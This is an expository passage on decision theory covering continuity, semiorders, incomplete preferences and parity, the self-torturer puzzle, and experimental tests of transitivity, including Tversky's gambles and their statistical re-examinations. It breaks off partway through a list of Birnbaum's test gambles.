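In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all the axioms of expected utility, but his defense of continuity requires a new principle, limit unexploitability. It rules out paying a fixed amount when the probability of getting nothing in return can be as close to 1 as we like. Suppose the sock owner has red socks and a cent, but would rather have green socks. She prefers red socks with any chance of immortality, however small, to green socks, so she also prefers them to red socks and a cent. A trader can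 therefore sell her a one-in-a-trillion chance of immortality for the cent, and she will almost certainly get nothing for it.

Yet if immortality really is infinitely more valuable to her than a cent, the one-in-a-trillion chance of it that she bought is worth the price. Gustafsson accepts that his argument is compelling only if the agent has no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference, and whether such differences are permissible is the point in dispute. The trade also requires a fee that matters less to her than the colour. If she values money on the same scale as immortality, even a hundredth of a cent outweighs the colour, so she would refuse the trade.

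A related worry is fanaticism. If all her money belongs to the lower level, she would pay everything she has for the smallest chance of G. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it recommends risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for the sake of something enormous. They also prove that the alternatives are unattractive, because a theory that is not reckless must either pass up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk or deny that "better than" is transitive. Fanaticism is a serious worry if the lower level contains most of what she cares about, but it is hardly one if she would sacrifice only the colour of her socks.

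Many theorists regard the Archimedean axiom as a technical convenience rather than a requirement of rationality. According to McCarthy and colleagues, people commonly hold that one may rationally prefer a comfortable life to every gamble between that life with an extra dollar and being tortured to death, however small the chance of torture. *Value and unacceptable risk* (2005) formulates a weaker principle, "continuity for easy cases", which is harder to reject. Under this principle, if A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, then B is exactly as good as some gamble between A and C.

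This principle makes the sock owner's preference somewhat harder to defend. Suppose that G were only an extra century of life. We could then go from red socks to green socks, then to green socks and an extra minute of life, and so on up to the century, in steps that each seem slight. If the principle holds at every step, each improvement is a finite multiple of the one before it, and the colour of the socks must be worth some positive chance of the century. To avoid this conclusion, she would have to say that a single minute of life is infinitely more valuable to her than the colour, and so not a slight improvement. She has an easier reply if the prize is immortality, because adding minutes never turns a finite life into an infinite one. Her preference is therefore much easier to defend when the prize is different in kind from everything below it than when it is a large amount of something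 that also comes in small amounts.

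## Coffee with one more grain of sugar

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory for people who, unlike the collector and the sock owner, do not notice every difference they care about. In his example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and we prepare 401 cups for her. Cup 0 contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five. She cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so she is indifferent between any cup and the next, yet she prefers cup 0 to cup 400. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes the example and notes that the economist Armstrong had already argued in 1939 that indifference is not always transitive.

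No ordinary utility function can represent the drinker's preferences. Since she is indifferent between cups 0 and 1, they would need the same number, as would cups 1 and 2, and so on up to cup 400. Cup 0 would then have the same number as cup 400, but she prefers cup 0, so its number would have to be higher. The obstacle is that her preferences are not a weak order, because her indifference is not transitive, although her strict preferences are. For the collector, the obstacle was the number of slight preferences.

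### A utility function with a threshold

Luce kept the idea that every outcome has a utility, but changed the rule that connects utility with preference. The drinker prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + d,

where d is a positive threshold. Otherwise she may be able to taste no difference, or she may taste one and not care. Suppose that each extra hundredth of a cube lowers her utility by 1, and that d is 50. She then prefers any cup to one that is at least 51 places further along, and is indifferent between cups that are 50 places apart or closer.

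The idea of a threshold comes from psychology. In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) trace it to Ernst Weber, who asked in 1834 how much heavier one weight must be than another before a person notices. According to Weber's law, the smallest noticeable increase is proportional to the starting amount. If the drinker needs 10 per cent more sugar to taste a difference, she needs a tenth of a cube more when the coffee contains one cube and four tenths when it contains four. The threshold is constant only if we measure sugar on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. A threshold of 50 places throughout is therefore a simplification. Luce's theory lets the threshold vary with the level of utility.

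Luce called the resulting pattern of preference a semiorder. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, reduced his axioms to three, which must hold for any outcomes w, x, y and z:

- Irreflexivity: she does not prefer x to itself.
- Intervality: if she prefers w to x and y to z, then she prefers w to z or y to x.
- Semitransitivity: if she prefers w to x and x to y, then she prefers w to z or z to y.

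Anyone who follows the threshold rule satisfies all three. Irreflexivity holds because no outcome is more than d above itself. For intervality, if w is more than d above x, and y is more than d above z, then whichever of w and y has the higher utility is more than d above both x and z. For semitransitivity, if w is more than d above x, and x is more than d above y, then w is more than 2d above y, so any z is more than d below w or more than d above y.

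The axioms also make strict preference transitive. If she prefers w to x and x to y, intervality implies that she prefers w to y or x to x, and irreflexivity rules out the second. A semiorder therefore never contains a cycle of strict preferences, although cycles can arise if a second consideration, such as price, decides between options within the threshold of each other.

According to the Scott–Suppes theorem, the axioms are also sufficient when the set of outcomes is finite. A person's preferences over a finite set form a semiorder exactly when a utility function represents them by the threshold rule, and d can be any positive number.

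The theorem can fail on infinite sets, even for preferences that an ordinary utility function represents. Suppose someone notices every step in the earlier series of utilities −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on, with a best outcome at 0. Her preferences satisfy the three axioms. But with a fixed threshold d, each outcome's utility would have to be more than d above the previous one's, so the utilities would rise without limit and no number would be high enough for the best outcome. A fixed threshold therefore allows only finitely many noticeable steps between two outcomes. Representing preferences that become slight without limit requires a threshold that also shrinks, as Luce's variable threshold can.

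### Slight differences and third options

The threshold rule gives cups 0 and 1 different utilities, although the drinker has no preference between them. Her comparisons with cup 51 can justify giving cup 0 the higher utility. She prefers cup 0 to cup 51, which is 51 places away, but does not prefer cup 1 to cup 51, which is only 50 places away.

Scott and Suppes turn this into a general definition. Option A ranks at least as high as option B if she prefers A to everything she prefers B to, and if everything she prefers to A she also prefers to B. By this definition, each of the 401 cups ranks above the next. Near the sweet end, where there is no cup 51 places further along, neighbouring cups can be compared with a less sweet cup instead. For example, she prefers cup 349 to cup 400 but not to cup 399, so cup 399 ranks above cup 400.

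For any semiorder, ranking options by how they compare with third options produces a weak order. Intervality and semitransitivity ensure this by preventing one such comparison from putting x above y while another puts y above x. If she prefers x but not y to one option, that comparison puts x above y. If she also preferred y but not x to another option, she would violate intervality. If she also preferred another option to x but not to y, she would violate semitransitivity.

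Scott and Suppes use the recovered ranking to prove their theorem. They set the threshold at 1 and assign numbers to the outcomes from the bottom of the ranking upwards. Each new outcome gets a number more than 1 above those of the outcomes she finds worse, and at most 1 above those of the outcomes she cannot separate from it. If there are four outcomes and she can separate any two except neighbours, the numbers can be 0, 1/2, 4/3 and 17/8. So although her indifference is intransitive, an ordinary utility function represents the recovered ranking.

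The ranking we can recover depends on which third options exist. If we keep only cups 0 to 60, then cups 10 to 50 all tie, because none of them is more than 50 places from any other cup. If we keep only cups 0 to 50, she has no preferences at all. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that unequal utilities can represent even an empty preference if they all lie within one threshold of each other. The differences between the utilities then correspond to nothing in her choices.

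The spacing of the options also matters. Suppose we add a cup with half a step more sugar than cup 0. None of the original cups would reveal a difference between the two. But a cup at place 50.5 would, because she would prefer cup 0 to it but would not prefer the new cup to it. If the amount of sugar can vary continuously and the range is wide enough, then for any difference in utility, however slight, some third cup will reveal it. Argenziano and Gilboa guarantee this by assuming that utilities cover the whole real line. Under that assumption, even a person with a coarse palate can have arbitrarily slight differences in utility that follow from her own preferences.

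The method also needs a perfectly sharp and stable threshold. Suppose the drinker compares cup 0 with cup 51 on a day when her threshold is 52, and cup 1 with cup 51 on a day when it is 48. The method would then rank cup 1 above cup 0. A real drinker's threshold surely varies by more than a hundredth of a cube, so a single round of tasting would not recover the ranking reliably.

It is also unclear whether the recovered ranking expresses a preference. If the drinker wants less sugar regardless of taste, perhaps for her health, cup 0 is slightly better by her own standards, and a friend choosing for her should pick it. But if she cares only about taste, and cups 0 and 1 taste the same to her, the friend has no reason to choose one over the other when no third cup is on offer.

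### The size of an unnoticed difference

Comparisons with third options can rank two near-identical cups but reveal little about how far apart their utilities are. Argenziano and Gilboa show that one can stretch or squeeze the utilities within an interval of length d freely, provided that the same distortion repeats in every later interval. With a threshold of 50, the step from cup 0 to cup 1 could be worth 45 and the next 49 steps could share the remaining 5, if this pattern repeats every 50 cups. The drinker's preferences would be the same as if every step were worth 1.

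Larger differences are less arbitrary, because we can count the thresholds they contain. Whichever utilities we choose, cup 0 is more than seven and at most eight thresholds above cup 400. Counting thresholds therefore measures strength of preference without using gambles or frequencies of choice. Argenziano and Gilboa apply this measure to money. A starving person notices what the first dollar of daily spending buys, but someone who already spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice another dollar. The second hundred dollars therefore probably contains fewer noticeable improvements than the first.

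The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that a just-noticeable increase in pleasure should count equally for everyone. This would let us compare one person's slight preference with another's, which we can't do from their choices between gambles alone. Argenziano and Gilboa defend the proposal with an example in which two colleagues, one of whom uses a wheelchair, want the parking space next to their office. Two extra steps make a noticeable difference only to the wheelchair user, so counting noticeable differences favours giving her the space. The proposal seems less attractive for coffee. A person with a keener palate can notice more differences in sweetness between one cube of sugar and five, so her preference would count for more, even if she cared about it less.

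Thresholds also conflict with expected utility theory. If the drinker applies her threshold of 50 to expected utilities, she prefers cup 0 to cup 100, since their utilities differ by 100. Suppose she must then choose between two gambles. The first gives her a one in ten chance of cup 0, the second gives her the same chance of cup 100, and both give her cup 400 otherwise. Their expected utilities differ by only 10, so she is indifferent. But the usual independence axiom for strict preferences requires her to prefer the first gamble.

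Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, cites Fishburn's result that a semiorder over gambles that satisfies the standard independence axiom must be a weak order, which rules out intransitive indifference. Koida therefore weakens the axiom so that mixing two options with a third can turn a preference into indifference, but cannot reverse the preference or turn indifference into preference. The weaker axiom reasonably describes someone who overlooks small differences in expected utility, but adopting it means giving up part of the standard case for using gambles to measure preferences.

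### Noise instead of a threshold

In 1959, Luce proposed a different model of imperfect discrimination. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, compares the two. In the later model, every option x has a positive value v(x), and a person who faces x and y chooses x with probability

v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

If we write v(x) as e^u(x) and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^u(x), this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose each extra hundredth of a cube lowers u by 0.02. The drinker then chooses cup 0 over cup 1 about 50.5 per cent of the time and over cup 50 about 73 per cent of the time. Between cups 0 and 400, she chooses the sweeter one about once in 3,000 choices.

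In this model, a slight difference affects the choice between the two cups, so we can detect and measure it by observing enough choices, without a third option. In the threshold model, by contrast, the step from cup 0 to cup 1 could be almost any fraction of the threshold.

Horan argues that the threshold model does not specify how the drinker chooses between cups 0 and 1. The noise model does, but unlike the threshold model, it always leaves some chance that she will pick an option she finds far worse. Horan's combined model has two stages. The drinker first eliminates every option that is clearly inferior to another one on offer, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their values.

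We can also measure differences above the threshold, because the combined model still has frequencies for neighbouring cups. If she always takes cup 0 rather than cup 400, we cannot infer from that choice alone how much better she finds it. But her odds of choosing each cup over the next are about 1.02 to 1, and multiplying the odds for all 400 neighbouring pairs gives cup 0 a value about 3,000 times that of cup 400.

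If we add a threshold of 50 places to the numbers above, she chooses cup 0 over cup 50 about 73 per cent of the time and over cup 51 every time. A hundredth of a cube seems unlikely to make that much difference anywhere on the scale.

We can instead derive a threshold from noise by saying that she prefers x to y if she chooses it more than 75 per cent of the time. By the formula, she does so when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. This is the threshold rule, so the preferences we attribute to her form a semiorder. The threshold is 55 places with this cut-off, but it would be 21 with a cut-off of 60 per cent and 110 with one of 90 per cent, so its size depends partly on the cut-off and not only on her palate. The research on weights fits this account better than it fits a sharp threshold. The chance of picking out the heavier weight rises gradually from one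 half as the difference grows, and 75 per cent is only the usual convention for saying that people notice it.

### A small bonus and a different career

People can also lack a preference between options that they can easily tell apart. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, in which neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay clearly improves the legal career, but it does not seem to make it better than the career in philosophy.

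This is the basis of the small-improvement argument, which Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, traces to a 1974 paper by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. It goes as follows:

1. She does not prefer law to philosophy, or philosophy to law.
2. She prefers law with the bonus to law without it.
3. She does not prefer law with the bonus to philosophy.
4. If she were indifferent between law and philosophy, then by transitivity she would prefer law with the bonus to philosophy.
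5. So she is not indifferent between law and philosophy.

Since she neither prefers one career to the other nor regards them as equally good, her preferences are incomplete.

The coffee drinker's preferences have the same form. She prefers cup 0 to cup 51, but has no preference between cup 25 and either of them. If we knew only about three options, a threshold could explain the choice of career too, but it can't once we add a second bonus. Suppose the person choosing a career prefers law with $2,000 extra to law with $1,000 extra, and law with $1,000 extra to law with no bonus, but still has no preference between philosophy and any of the three. This violates semitransitivity. On the threshold model, the best legal career would be more than 2d above the worst, so philosophy could not be within d of both.

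The philosopher also prefers philosophy with an extra $1,000 to philosophy without it, but she does not prefer it to law. Together with her preferences about the legal bonus, this violates intervality. It also makes the method of third options contradict itself. Law with the bonus is better than law but not better than philosophy, so the method ranks philosophy above law. Philosophy with the bonus is better than philosophy but not better than law, so the method also ranks law above philosophy. The coffee drinker has an ordinary ranking that third options can recover, despite her missing preferences, but the philosopher has no such ranking.

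Koida gives a similar example with gambles. Someone might prefer $101 for certain to $100 for certain, but have no preference between either of them and a coin toss for $50 or $200. The first comparison is easy, although the difference is small, because $101 is better in every respect, while the coin toss is better in one respect and worse in another. Koida's model allows for both cases by letting the threshold depend on the kind of difference between the options. The threshold is finite when the person fails to tell the options apart, and infinite when their tastes are unsettled.

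### Several utility functions at once

If the person choosing a career has not decided how much money matters compared with ideas, we can give her one utility function for each view she takes seriously. Two might look like this:

| Career | Utility if money matters more | Utility if ideas matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 3 |
| Law with $1,000 extra | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 5 |

She prefers one career to another if its utility is at least as high in both columns and higher in at least one. The bonus raises the utility of law in both columns, so she prefers law with the bonus to law without it. Philosophy has a lower utility than either legal career in the first column and a higher one in the second, so she has no preference between philosophy and either of them. If every further $1,000 adds another 0.1 in each column, she will prefer law to philosophy once the bonus reaches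 $20,000. A single cent adds a millionth in each column, so she prefers a legal career that pays one cent more to an otherwise identical one. A set of utility functions can therefore represent an extremely slight preference between near-identical options and no preference between very different ones.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 which incomplete preferences over gambles can be represented this way. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced an earlier approach in 1962. It uses a single function that agrees with all of a person's preferences but may add others. The average of the two columns is such a function. It gives law and philosophy 4.5 each and law with the bonus 4.6, so it ranks the two legal careers correctly but also ranks law with the bonus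 above philosophy, a preference she does not have.

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that if she always maximises such a function, she will never choose an option when she prefers another one on offer. But the function cannot show where she is undecided, or which other choices would have been compatible with her preferences.

A weakness of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's method is that some functions in the set can ignore slight preferences. If the second column ignored money, for instance, it would give both legal careers a utility of 3, and someone who maximised that function alone might turn down the bonus. Evren identifies preferences that can be represented by a set in which every function respects every strict preference. The main condition is that a strict preference must remain strict after any sufficiently small change to either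 gamble.

### Disagreement over what the bonus shows

The small-improvement argument assumes transitivity to reject completeness. Raleigh points out that we can just as easily assume completeness and reject transitivity. The person must then be indifferent between law and philosophy, since she prefers neither. But she prefers law with the bonus to law and not to philosophy, so transitivity fails. The example shows only that the two axioms cannot both hold for these preferences, and we need some other reason to decide which one to give up. Raleigh also mentions an experiment by Messerli and Reuter in which most people seemed to violate transitivity in such cases.

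The choice between the axioms depends partly on what indifference means. If it is only the absence of a preference, as in the model of the coffee drinker, it is not strange for indifference to be intransitive. If it is a judgement that two options are equally good, transitivity is much harder to give up, because one should be able to replace an option with another that is exactly as good. A person who thought the careers exactly equal would have no reason not to let $1,000 decide between them. Under the second meaning, incompleteness seems the better explanation.

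Donald Regan rejects the example. In his view, a fully rational person would judge only that she does not know which career is better, not that neither is. This does not explain the pattern if she handles uncertainty by maximising expected utility. Law and philosophy would then each have a single expected utility, and if the two were equal, adding any bonus to one career would make her prefer it. Regan's reply works better if she is also unsure of the expected utilities. She may suspect that one career is better by far more than $1,000 is worth without knowing which.

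Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute such cases to vagueness. The phrase "a better career" may be too imprecise to settle how law compares with philosophy, just as "bald" is too imprecise to settle whether some people are bald. Each way of making the phrase precise would give a complete ranking. A set of utility functions can represent these rankings too, so the mathematics alone does not distinguish vagueness from unsettled tastes.

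Chang proposes instead that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, illustrates it with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems the greater artist, and a slight improvement in one would not make him greater than the other, so they are not equally great. To show that they are still comparable, Chang starts with an artist of Michelangelo's kind who is clearly worse than Mozart, and improves him in small steps, in one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Since no single small improvement should make an artist who is comparable with Mozart incomparable with him, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart.

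The argument from small steps has the same form as an argument that the coffee drinker must be indifferent between cups 0 and 400. Rabinowicz notes the objection that comparability may be vague, and so could fade along the sequence without disappearing at any particular step. Chang accepts that her case is incomplete until she has ruled out vagueness, and argues separately that parity is different from vagueness. By itself, the sequence of improvements does little to show that parity exists.

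Rabinowicz clarifies parity by connecting value with rationally permissible preferences. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher. Two options are on a par if some permissible rankings place the first higher and others place the second higher. To distinguish parity from incomparability, he also allows rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked. If law and philosophy are on a par, two equally well-informed people can choose different careers without either making a mistake, although both must prefer law with the bonus to law without it.

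## The self-torturer and cycles made of small steps

The person choosing between law and philosophy has too few preferences for a utility function. A person can also have a clear preference at every step and still have preferences that form a cycle. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. A man agrees to wear it. Once a week he may compare as many settings as he likes, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He may then leave it there or receive $10,000 to advance it by one setting. He may never turn it back.

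Each week, the next setting seems better to the self-torturer, because he would feel no worse and have another $10,000. But settings that are far apart feel different, and the highest ones are so painful that he would gladly give up his $10 million to return to 0. Quinn thought that most of us resemble the self-torturer in some way, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

A utility function for these preferences would have to satisfy

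u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(1,000) < u(0),

so u(0) would be less than itself. The collector of gold had too many outcomes for a utility function, but here there are only 1,001. Giving each outcome a list of numbers, as we did for the sock owner, would not help, because comparisons between lists are transitive too. Nor would a threshold like the coffee drinker's, since a semiorder never contains a cycle of strict preferences.

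We can still represent the preferences if we attach numbers to pairs of outcomes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reviews models with a function v(x, y) that is positive when a person prefers x to y and changes sign when x and y are swapped. For the self-torturer, v(n + 1, n) is positive at every setting n below 1,000, and so is v(0, 1,000). But such a function does not measure how good any setting is, and it does not determine where he should stop.

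### A money pump with 1,001 trades

The usual argument against cyclical preferences is the money pump, which *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes with three options. Suppose someone has x and prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. He should be willing to exchange x for y, y for z, and z for x, paying a little each time. He then has x again and less money.

Quinn's man is safe from this because he is not allowed to turn the dial back. Suppose a trader lets him turn it back and charges a fee of c for every trade. In each of the first 1,000 trades, he moves up one setting and receives $10,000 minus the fee. In the last trade, he returns to 0, hands back the $10 million and pays the fee again, which leaves him 1,001c poorer than when he started.

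The strength of his preferences limits the fee for each trade, but not the number of trades he will accept. If he thinks a step makes him no less comfortable, he will pay almost $10,000 for it, so the trader can charge $100 per trade and take $100,100 in a round. If his preferences were so slight that he would pay only a cent per trade, he would lose $10.01 in a round. But the trader could repeat the round, and after 100 rounds he would have lost $1,001, provided his preferences stayed the same as he got poorer. A finer dial would barely change his loss per round. If each step were a tenth as large and he would pay only a tenth of a cent for it, a round would contain 10,001 trades and cost him just over $10.

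He can refuse to trade once he sees what is happening, but then he has to turn down something he prefers to what he has. And Quinn's original story has no trader. If the man follows his preferences every week, he ends up at setting 1,000 with no way back, although he would rather have stayed at 0.

### Is every step an improvement?

Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore defended transitivity in 2006 by distinguishing two versions of the puzzle. In one, a further step never makes the self-torturer perceptibly worse off. They argued that this version contradicts itself. If setting 1 felt exactly like setting 0, setting 2 exactly like setting 1, and so on, then setting 1,000 would feel exactly like setting 0. So two settings that he cannot tell apart need not feel exactly the same, and a step that he cannot detect may still make him slightly worse off.

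Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in 1997 that Quinn's reasoning fails at a similar point. A difference in pain that the self-torturer misses in one comparison can show up in the average of many reports, and the weekly experiments would let him look for it. He could also compare neighbouring settings with a third one, as the coffee drinker did with her cups.

In Voorhoeve and Binmore's other version, a step may noticeably increase the self-torturer's pain, but the increase always seems small next to $10,000. They regard this as reasoning by similarity, in which he ignores the pain because neighbouring settings are almost equally painful, and decides by the money. They argue that a rational person who saw where this reasoning led would revise his preferences.

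*Puzzle of self torturer* (2011), a blog post, suggests asking which setting would in fact be best for him before asking which one he should choose. Suppose that every step adds 0.01 units of pain and that the money he has after n steps is worth 2 ln(1 + n/50), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each further $10,000 is then worth less than the one before. His utility at setting n is

u(n) = 2 ln(1 + n/50) − 0.01n.

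| Setting | Money received | Value of the money | Pain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | $1 million | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 150 | $1.5 million | 2.77 | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| 200 | $2 million | 3.22 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 500 | $5 million | 4.80 | 5.00 | −0.20 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 6.09 | 10.00 | −3.91 |

At the best setting, the money gains value at the same rate as the pain increases, so 2/(50 + n) = 0.01 and n = 150. The first $10,000 is worth about 0.04, four times the pain that comes with it. The 151st $10,000 is worth 0.009975, slightly less than the pain it brings. From setting 468 on, he is worse off than if he had never started.

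In this model, the self-torturer's preferences don't form a cycle, and the claim that he prefers every step is false. Each of the last 850 steps makes him worse off by at most 0.0081, but together they make him 5.18 worse off. Someone who rounds each 0.01 of pain down to zero will have overlooked ten units of pain after a thousand steps.

Step 150 is worth taking and step 151 is not, even though step 151 would make him worse off by only 0.000025, which he has no hope of noticing. This cutoff might seem absurd, but because steps near it make so little difference, he does not need to find the exact setting. If he stops at 140 or 160, he is less than 0.003 worse off than at the best setting, and stopping anywhere between 100 and 200 gives him at least 94 per cent of the greatest possible gain.

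Someone could still insist that the last $10,000 is worth the extra pain, even to a man who already has $9.99 million and is in agony. If that man also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, his preferences are cyclical and no utility function can represent them. But he cannot defend them by pointing out that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, because the man in the model cannot feel it either.

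### Keeping the preferences and changing the theory

Quinn thought the self-torturer should pick an acceptable stopping point and stick to it, without having to change his preferences. In *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Chrisoula Andreou points out that the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which judges choices by how well they serve a person's own preferences, does not support this advice. When he reaches his chosen setting, the next one is still available and he still prefers it. According to the theory, he should not forgo something he prefers all things considered.

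Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman concluded that the theory needs revision. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009) reports on a seminar at which Tenenbaum presented an early version of their 2012 paper. They argued that people have vague projects, whose success or failure does not depend on any particular moment. The self-torturer may want a life without serious pain, and no single step ruins it. If rationality requires him to carry out this project as well as satisfy his preferences at each moment, he may stop at a reasonable setting even though he prefers the next one.

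Luke Elson replied in 2016 that the puzzle may be only an instance of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, although removing enough grains does. Nobody gives up arithmetic because of that paradox, and Elson did not think the self-torturer was a better reason to give up utility maximisation. The numerical model supports him to some extent, because it produces a broad range of reasonable stopping points with an ordinary utility function. That range is much of what vague projects were meant to explain. But the result depends on the man not preferring every step, and Tenenbaum and Raffman's account is for people who sincerely do.

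### Tversky's gambles

Tversky describes a car buyer who begins with the simplest model, at $2,089. He adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, because the difference seems negligible. He then adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and so on, until the car costs $2,593. At that point he may prefer the simplest car again, because he is not willing to pay $504 for all the accessories together.

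To explain such patterns, Tversky proposed a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. A person compares two options on the more important dimension first, but if the difference is within some threshold, she decides by the second dimension. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence. Since test scores are unreliable, she ignores IQ differences of up to three points and hires the more experienced candidate instead. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Ben 123 and four years, and Carl 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Carl, because neither IQ difference exceeds three points. But Carl's IQ is six points higher than Ann's, so the employer prefers Carl to Ann.

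A person's preferences can form a cycle even if she gives some weight to every dimension. Tversky also considered people who compare options one dimension at a time and add up the advantages and disadvantages. He proved that with three or more dimensions, such a person's preferences are transitive only if she weights each difference in proportion to its size. If she gives small differences less than their proportionate weight, her preferences form a cycle over some set of options, although she may never encounter those options.

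To look for cycles in real choices, Tversky designed five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so that participants could easily overlook a difference of 1/24. He expected some of them to choose the larger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard undergraduates tended to do this, and he invited them back for five weekly sessions. Each of them chose 20 times between each pair of gambles.

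One student chose gamble a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but also chose e over a 17 times. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight students had intransitive preferences, and the violations were statistically significant for five.

Fewer people made potentially intransitive choices when the steps were larger. Tversky showed three versions of the gambles to 36 other students. Thirteen met his criterion for potential intransitivity with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the differences between neighbouring chances of winning. In another experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills, and he again found more cycles than transitive preferences would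 predict. None of the participants realised that their choices were intransitive. When shown the evidence, one said he must have made a mistake, but he found the lexicographic rule a reasonable way to choose once Tversky had explained it.

### Variable choices and cyclical preferences

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate a flaw in Tversky's standard with a professor who meets a student three times a week. She always prefers the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays, she therefore ranks the alumni centre above the library and the library above the coffee shop. On Wednesdays, the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each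 two thirds of the time. Her combined choices look cyclical, although her preferences are transitive every day.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that people have some transitive ranking at every moment but that it may change from one moment to the next. This still restricts how often they can make each choice. For any three options x, y and z,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

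For example, the student described above chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent. On the hypothesis, the student ranks c above a 30 per cent of the time and e above c 40 per cent. At least 30 per cent of the student's rankings must therefore have a above c and c above e, and so a above e. But the student chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time, or 3 times out of 20 instead of at least 6.

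Such a shortfall can be due to chance. This student violated six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles, but violations at least this large overall would occur about a third of the time if the hypothesis were true. Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one of the six did so significantly, and another was borderline. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that, with the correct statistics, only one of the violations was significant even by Tversky's standard.

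Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected for signs of intransitivity. They adjusted Tversky's prizes for inflation and added two more sets of gambles, one in which all the gambles had the same average winnings and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. The students again chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in a set, with unrelated choices in between to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. Of the 54 sets of results, two significantly violated the inequalities, and both came from the same student. At the usual 5 per cent level, one would expect two or three such violations by chance. In simulations, the test detected 77 per cent of randomly generated violations, so it was not especially weak.

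Near-identical options make the usual way of counting cycles particularly misleading. Participants in most of these experiments can't say that they have no preference, so those who are indifferent have to choose at random. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a technical companion by the same team, points out that random choices are more likely to contain a cycle when there are more options. With three options, two of the eight possible patterns of choices contain a cycle, and with five, 904 of the 1,024 do. A person who can't tell five options apart will therefore usually produce a cycle without having cyclical preferences. *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences* (Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2012) later found that people's choices fit a model in which their rankings vary but are always weak orders,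 which allow ties.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* also found that patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes chose less consistently, but not intransitively.

### Later tests

Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that many individual results in six replications of Tversky's experiment violate his standard in the way his theory predicts. But as the example of the professor's meetings shows, such violations may only reflect changing preferences.

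The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argues in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) that the inequalities are not a reliable test either. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x a third of the time, has all three preferences reversed another third of the time, and ranks x above y above z the rest of the time. She then chooses x over y, y over z, and x over z two thirds of the time each. These frequencies satisfy the inequalities, although her preferences are cyclical two thirds of the time. Random errors can also make a person with a single, stable ranking violate the inequalities.

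Birnbaum's solution is to ask each question twice in the same session. If the answers differ, he attributes this to error, and if they change consistently between sessions, to a real change of preference. He used gambles from Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, such as these three, each of which has three equally likely prizes in pounds:

- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
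- Z: 27, 5 or 5

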